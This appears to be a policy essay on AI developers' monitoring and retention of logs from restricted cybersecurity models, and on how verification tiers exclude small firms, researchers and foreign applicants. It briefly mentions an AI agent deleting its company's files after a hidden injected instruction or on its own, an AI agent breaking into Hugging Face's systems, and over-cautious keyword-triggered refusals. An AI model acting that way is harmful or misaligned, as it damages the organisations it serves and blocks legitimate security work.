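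In the balancing test, Anthropic can cite its limits on who reads the logs and its promise, as reported by Forrester, to use the data only for safety. The main considerations against Anthropic are the content itself and the fact that people named in prompts can't object to storage they don't know about. According to its November 2025 policy, Anthropic kept flagged content for up to two years and safety classifier scores for up to seven. A security tester whose legitimate work set off a classifier could therefore have a suspicious score on file long after the 30 days. Developers should delete the score when a reviewer clears the alert.

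The GDPR protects information about people, not trade secrets, and it allows storage that passes its tests, so CX Today goes too far in writing that storing proprietary data violates it. The weak point is applying the same retention rule to every model. A developer has a good case for keeping 30 days of traffic from a model that writes exploits, but a weaker one for a public model whose other safeguards already block most requests for exploits.

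The United Kingdom has removed the balancing part of the test for some purposes. Since 5 February 2026, UK law has had a new lawful basis called "recognised legitimate interest", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). WAPI's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* says it covers detecting, investigating and preventing crime. The UK regulator's guidance, ICO's *What is the recognised legitimate interest basis?*, states that organisations using it don't have to do a balancing test but must still show that their use of the data is necessary. A developer in Britain would therefore still have to justify the 30 days, and would need another basis for monitoring conduct that breaks its own rules but no law.

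### What each remedy gives up

| Remedy | Whom or what it protects against | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter retention | Thieves and courts that arrive after deletion | Detection of attacks spread over a longer period |
| Automated review only | Careless or curious reviewers | A person who can confirm misuse and clear false alarms |
| Customer-held keys | The developer's staff, and anyone who breaks into the developer | The developer's evidence against a dishonest customer |
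| Recorded human access | Reviewers who read without a good reason | Almost nothing, but the data still exists |
| Narrow alert categories | Use of the logs for unrelated purposes | Detection of misuse outside the categories |

Fully automated review can harm the people whose privacy it seems to protect best. Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers help by clearing false positives. If software alone closed an independent programmer's account, the programmer could lose their income over a mistake that a reviewer would have noticed in a minute. The GDPR also restricts purely automated decisions that seriously affect someone, so a person should read the conversations behind a serious alert before any lasting penalty.

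Customer-held keys give the customer more work as well as more control. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research told CBINEWS that zero data retention only moves the burden of investigating an incident. He added that OpenAI's system detects misuse but does not give a company a forensic record. If a thief uses the bank's key and the system stored only a few of the requests, the bank may be unable to reconstruct what the thief did. It would need fuller logs of its own, which would again contain its employees' and clients' information.

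Recording each time a person reads a customer's logs takes little effort and should be standard. The record is more useful if the customer can see it, since the customer is more likely than the developer to complain when someone reads the logs without good reason. Anthropic offers such access records to eligible organisations. Small customers need them at least as much as large ones, because they can rarely send an auditor. Hardware attestation can also prove which software opened the logs.

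If monitoring is limited to narrow categories, the developer has to decide in advance what is serious enough to look for. Monitoring for attempts to build weapons or signs of stolen credentials is easy to defend. If the list grows to include rudeness or criticism of the company, employees will have good reason to stop asking the model questions. Customers should therefore get notice of any new category before it takes effect.

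None of these remedies does much for people named in prompts. The bank can help them by replacing names and account numbers with codes before a prompt leaves its systems, then restoring the originals in the answer. The model can still draft the letter about the overdue loan. The software that makes the replacements will miss some details in free text, such as the wife's illness, but a thief or a court would find it harder to tell whose wife was ill.

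### The case for accepting some monitoring

Defenders of monitoring answer that attacks violate privacy too, often on a much larger scale. The Russian espionage group described in Anthropic's September report obtained over 300,000 national identity records. If logs help stop one such theft, they may protect far more people than they expose. This argument depends on how often monitoring stops an attack in time, and the evidence on that is weak.

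Monitoring can also benefit customers directly. A thief who has a bank's API key may see the bank's data, and the bank may be billed and blamed for what the thief does. An AI agent can delete the files of the company that runs it if someone hijacks it with a hidden instruction or if it behaves destructively by itself. Stolen keys are hard to detect from single requests, so a bank that refuses all storage of its requests also gives up some protection for itself and its clients.

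Refusing access altogether also has privacy costs, because the bank would be slower to fix flaws that criminals could use to reach its clients' accounts. One customer Anthropic quotes says the new safeguards allow it to use AI in regulated and highly sensitive parts of its business for the first time. Anthropic chose these endorsements to promote its product, but some companies would plausibly not have used the model without the safeguards.

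These are good arguments for monitoring, but not for requiring the developer to keep every conversation. The time, network address and volume of requests may be enough to raise the first alert about a stolen API key. If thousands of requests suddenly arrive at night from an unfamiliar address using the bank's API key, software can pause the key and ask the bank about it before anyone reads a prompt. A thief who copies the bank's normal usage would escape this check, so the bank would still need some record of the content, ideally encrypted with a key the bank holds.

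## Who loses access, and what would widen it

Monitoring requires somebody to manage encryption keys, check who has read the logs and maintain the software that removes names from prompts. The bank already employs people who can do this. The two-person security firm, a university laboratory or a volunteer who maintains open-source software would have to hire them or do the work themselves. If access depends on monitoring capacity, large organisations have an advantage, even if nobody intended it.

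### Why monitoring costs small customers more

Much of the cost of monitoring is fixed. Someone has to set up the logging, write the procedures, pay an auditor and be ready to open alerts, however few people use the model. In an invented example where this costs $150,000 a year, an organisation with 50,000 staff pays $3 a head and a firm with five pays $30,000 a head.

The comparison exaggerates the large organisation's advantage, because most of its staff will never use the restricted model. If only 100 of them do, it pays $1,500 per user, still a twentieth of what the small firm pays. A security firm may also gain more per person, since finding flaws is its whole business. But few firms of five could spend $150,000 a year on monitoring before earning anything from the model.

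Most of this money would go on staff, because storage is cheap. If someone has to be on duty at all hours to open serious alerts, the organisation must cover 168 hours a week. That takes 4.2 full-time employees working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. Putting people on call is cheaper, but the security firm's two partners would have to share all 168 hours.

Some of developers' security requirements also take a small organisation about as much work as a large one. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the controls an organisation needs for Red Team Access, the tier for writing exploits and attacking systems with permission. These controls include phishing-resistant logins, devices the organisation controls, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks. The partners could buy two laptops and two security keys cheaply, but setting up the network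 controls would take them nearly as much work as it would take a team of 75, the largest the tier allows.

### Small security firms and independent researchers

A small testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access with a single piece of evidence in its own name, such as a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws. Without such evidence, it needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent client reference or similar document.

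The two partners could therefore qualify if both hold a certificate, or if the firm has recently received credit for finding one flaw. Approval isn't guaranteed, and they would need a second approval to use the model for clients. A researcher who applies as an individual cannot get this tier, however good their record.

Approval can be quick, as one researcher found. The researcher, who writes the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) alone, asked Claude Code to help analyse a worm that looks for the login tokens of AI coding tools, including Claude Code. Claude refused. The researcher applied to the program at noon, citing published work on the worm, and was approved at 3:27 that afternoon. Claude then answered the same question.

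That was in spring 2026, when the program had only one level of access. The author also had public work to show, and concluded that this was what Anthropic was looking for. A researcher whose work is all under confidentiality agreements would have found it harder to apply.

Other researchers have complained about Fable 5's safeguards. Matt Suiche, a security veteran, said the model treated a request to write secure code as cybersecurity work and passed it to a weaker model, according to TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). He thought the safeguards reacted to keywords. People in the industry told InternetUA that even a verified user can get a full answer one day and a refusal the next.

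People with a bad experience have more reason to speak up, so these accounts don't show how common such problems are. Developers could show this by publishing how many applications they receive and approve, and how long applicants wait, with separate figures for individuals, small firms and large ones.

### Maintainers, universities and people without papers

Maintainers of open-source software are often volunteers, though banks and governments depend on their code. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* describes advanced security tools as a luxury once limited to organisations with large budgets and dedicated teams. Maintainers can now apply as individuals for Anthropic's lowest tier, Defense Access. That tier covers checking whether a reported flaw is real, which is most of what maintainers need. Their main obstacles are probably money and time.

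Universities can apply as organisations, but the requirements for Red Team Access suit companies better. Students often work on their own laptops and leave after a few years, so a professor would struggle to keep every device under the university's control. Anthropic offers 10,000 scientists free use of its Team plan for their research groups, but that plan qualifies only for Defense Access. This access applies to everyone on the plan, so a professor can't limit it to students who study malware. These difficulties are inferred from the rules, since no university appears to have published an account of being refused.

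People without accepted identity documents can lose access too. Anthropic requires the physical original, which excludes refugees who have lost their papers and people who have only a digital card. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish how many applicants fail for this reason. Unlike an independent researcher, an employee without papers may still get Defense Access through an employer, because only the person who applies for the organisation has to prove their identity.

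If developers start asking for professional certificates, they may exclude more people. Wybitul warns that some certificates are not available in every country, so some legitimate researchers could not obtain them.

### Customers outside the United States

A customer's country still affects access, although the June export order against foreign users lasted less than three weeks. *How to Use Claude Mythos* (2026), an unofficial guide from mythos.one, says that only US organisations could get Mythos 5.1 in September.

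According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company may turn an organisation away because of the laws where it operates or the risk that someone could compel it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It was working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad.

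It is reasonable to fear that a government could order a company to attack someone, because the company's own reviewers can't be expected to report it. But an honest firm in such a country can't change its government, and better logs won't get it access. The developer should tell the firm this plainly, so that it doesn't spend money on controls that can't help.

Honest people cannot apply for access if they live in a country the developer does not serve. A programmer in Iran who wants to protect a hospital cannot lawfully use Claude and will probably turn to an open-weight model, whose use no developer can monitor.

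### Who helped write the rules

Large organisations were the most visible participants in designing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the system that lets customers hold their own logs. Anthropic reports that it spoke with a quarter of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue. It also worked with an association whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Help Net Security objected that these buyers had selected themselves and did not represent the whole market.

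Anthropic has a good reply. Regulated firms have some of the hardest requirements, so a system that protects a bank's secrets well enough for its regulators should also protect a small firm's.

But the two partners mainly lack an independent reviewer, and a system that sends alerts to the customer doesn't give them one. Anthropic would have to consult firms of their size to design something for them.

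A similar complaint concerns the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing models, which most smaller developers have not seen. A coalition of more than 25 members, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wants the framework published and argues that the secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories, according to Stan (2026) in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*.

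The review gives an advantage to large developers, not large customers. It can take up to 30 days, so a small developer that doesn't know what officials will ask could lose a month of sales or more. Participation is voluntary, and the government plans to exempt US companies' open-weight models, which limits the harm. But if small developers gave up, customers whom OpenAI and Anthropic had turned away would have fewer places left to apply.

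OpenAI also objects to government control of access. When it had to limit GPT‑5.6 Sol to approved customers in June, it said such a process should not become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). It says it aims to give defensive tools to "legitimate actors large and small". To reach them, it wants to automate access decisions under its objective criteria over time.

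Automation would help small applicants, because a computer can check a thousand of them at little cost and without giving weight to a famous name. But objective criteria can still favour large organisations. For example, an in-house team applying for Anthropic's Red Team Access can prove that its company has a security program with an auditor's certificate or a bug bounty that has been paying outsiders for at least a year. Anyone can verify either one, but both cost money. A CVE credit is just as objective, and a skilled person can earn one without a budget.

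### What exclusion costs in security

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how refusals hindered the company's response after an AI agent broke into part of its systems in July. Staff wanted to use a frontier model to work out what the attacker had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. The log was full of real attack commands, so the commercial models they tried blocked the requests. They instead ran the open-weight model GLM‑5.2 on their own computers and, according to the company, finished in hours what would usually take days.

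Hugging Face adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and advises other companies to have their own model ready before an attack. Few small organisations can follow this advice. In *The safety penalty*, Cisco's security research group, Talos, considers it unrealistic for most security teams to run frontier-class models themselves. A small hospital with the same log might have had to read it by hand while the attacker was still in its network.

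The cost to open-source software is harder to judge, because maintainers can benefit from a model they never use. About 50 organisations in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly two months, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also searches widely used open-source software itself and reports the flaws to maintainers. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) dates its latest count to 2 November:

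| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Sent to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Sent to maintainers directly by Anthropic, possibly with false positives | 3,225 |

Maintainers can learn about a flaw without access to the model, but they still have to check each report, write a repair and make sure it breaks nothing. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits the pace. In June the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that almost none of the flaws found through Glasswing had been patched, and complained that Anthropic withheld the details (Schneier 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Volunteer maintainers may therefore need help with repairs more than they need the model.

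Nobody appears to have measured whether maintainers repair flaws faster when they have access to a restricted model. Anthropic could use its own records to compare repair times with and without access, though the maintainers who get access may already be better organised.

Wider access creates a security risk because each additional account can be stolen. A developer can reduce this risk by giving maintainers scan results instead of access to the permissive model. A stolen scan report would reveal the flaws in one project but couldn't be used to attack anything else. OpenAI said in April that its free scanning service had reached more than 1,000 open-source projects.

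### What would widen access

Some remedies already exist, though developers rarely publish how many people they reach.

| Remedy | Status | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring run by the developer | Standard in Anthropic's program | Not published |
| Monitoring service shared by small firms | None found | None |
| Sponsorship by an institution | Exists for open-source projects | Not published |
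| Free subscriptions | Temporary | Up to 10,000 maintainers and 10,000 scientists |
| Free security scans | Exist | Over 1,000 open-source projects by April |
| Credits for using models | Exist | $10 million from OpenAI; number of teams not published |
| Regional approval bodies | Proposed | None |
| Published criteria | Anthropic's are public; the White House's are not | All applicants to Anthropic |
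| Deadlines | Targets at Anthropic | All applicants for its two lower tiers |
| Appeals | Anthropic reviews individual blocks | Customers it has already approved |

The simplest way to spare small customers the fixed cost of monitoring is for the developer to do it. Anthropic requires data retention in its program, with some exemptions, and by default its staff can review what the software flags. The two partners then don't need their own reviewers, but they have to let Anthropic store their clients' information, and some clients will refuse.

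A shared service could help firms with such clients. Suppose it costs $400,000 a year and serves 200 firms of five people. Each firm then pays $2,000, or $400 a head, instead of $150,000. In the last version of the earlier comparison, honest organisations had to gain about $3,100 each after paying for monitoring for access to be better than denial. To gain that much, a firm would need a benefit of about $5,100 before monitoring costs if it used the shared service, but about $153,100 if it did its own monitoring. Whether monitored access is worthwhile for small firms may therefore depend on someone setting up such a service.

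According to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*, OpenAI plans to reach smaller defenders through intermediaries, such as companies that manage security for others, industry bodies and programs that the US cybersecurity agency supports. This suits a hospital that only wants its security flaws fixed, but not the two-person firm, which competes with the companies that get access.

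Institutional sponsors could vouch for maintainers, as universities would for biologists. The Linux Foundation's Alpha-Omega project already arranges access to Mythos for some maintainers. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, signed a contract for access and confirmed one flaw. The arrangement may not work for lesser-known maintainers, because a sponsor puts its reputation at risk and will tend to choose people it already trusts. Sponsors could correct for this by ranking projects according to how many other programs depend on them.

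Eligibility for free subscriptions depends on a cruder measure of importance. Anthropic gives maintainers six months of its Max plan, worth about $1,200, if their project has 5,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub or a million monthly downloads from npm, a registry of JavaScript code (The New Stack's *Anthropic and OpenAI are battling for the best open source maintainers*). Stars show how many people have bookmarked a project, and a small component inside thousands of programs may have few because hardly anyone knows they are using it. The download threshold helps only if the component is written in JavaScript.

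OpenAI has a similar offer with looser criteria. Both companies hope that influential programmers will get used to their tools, and maintainers who do will have to pay to keep using them after six months. Max subscribers can apply for Defense Access, so a maintainer who takes the offer can apply for a model that refuses less. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the company's $10 million in credits goes to teams with a proven record of finding and repairing flaws, so this program also leaves out newcomers.

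Wybitul proposes that developers work with regional authorities to handle applicants whose certificates they don't recognise, and approve people by hand in the meantime. A national cybersecurity agency in Kenya, for instance, could confirm that a local firm is genuine far more easily than a reviewer in San Francisco could. This would help firms that can't prove who they are, but not firms that US policy excludes or firms whose own government is the worry.

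Fast decisions on access matter most to people who are under attack. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, though high demand has made the second take longer. Two days is acceptable for planned work but too slow for an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, which spread over a weekend. Within an hour, a developer could give anyone who passes an identity check emergency access limited to analysing logs and malware, with a reviewer watching the session.

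Applicants also need a way to challenge a refusal. In an email published by Fintable (2026), Anthropic offers customers it has already approved a form for reporting a false positive, and promises to review the block. A rejected applicant can only apply again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence, which is little help to someone who doesn't know what was wrong with the first application. A large bank can call its account manager when something goes wrong, but a volunteer maintainer has only the form. Developers should give each rejected applicant a reason, a review by someone who had no part in the decision, and a date for the answer.
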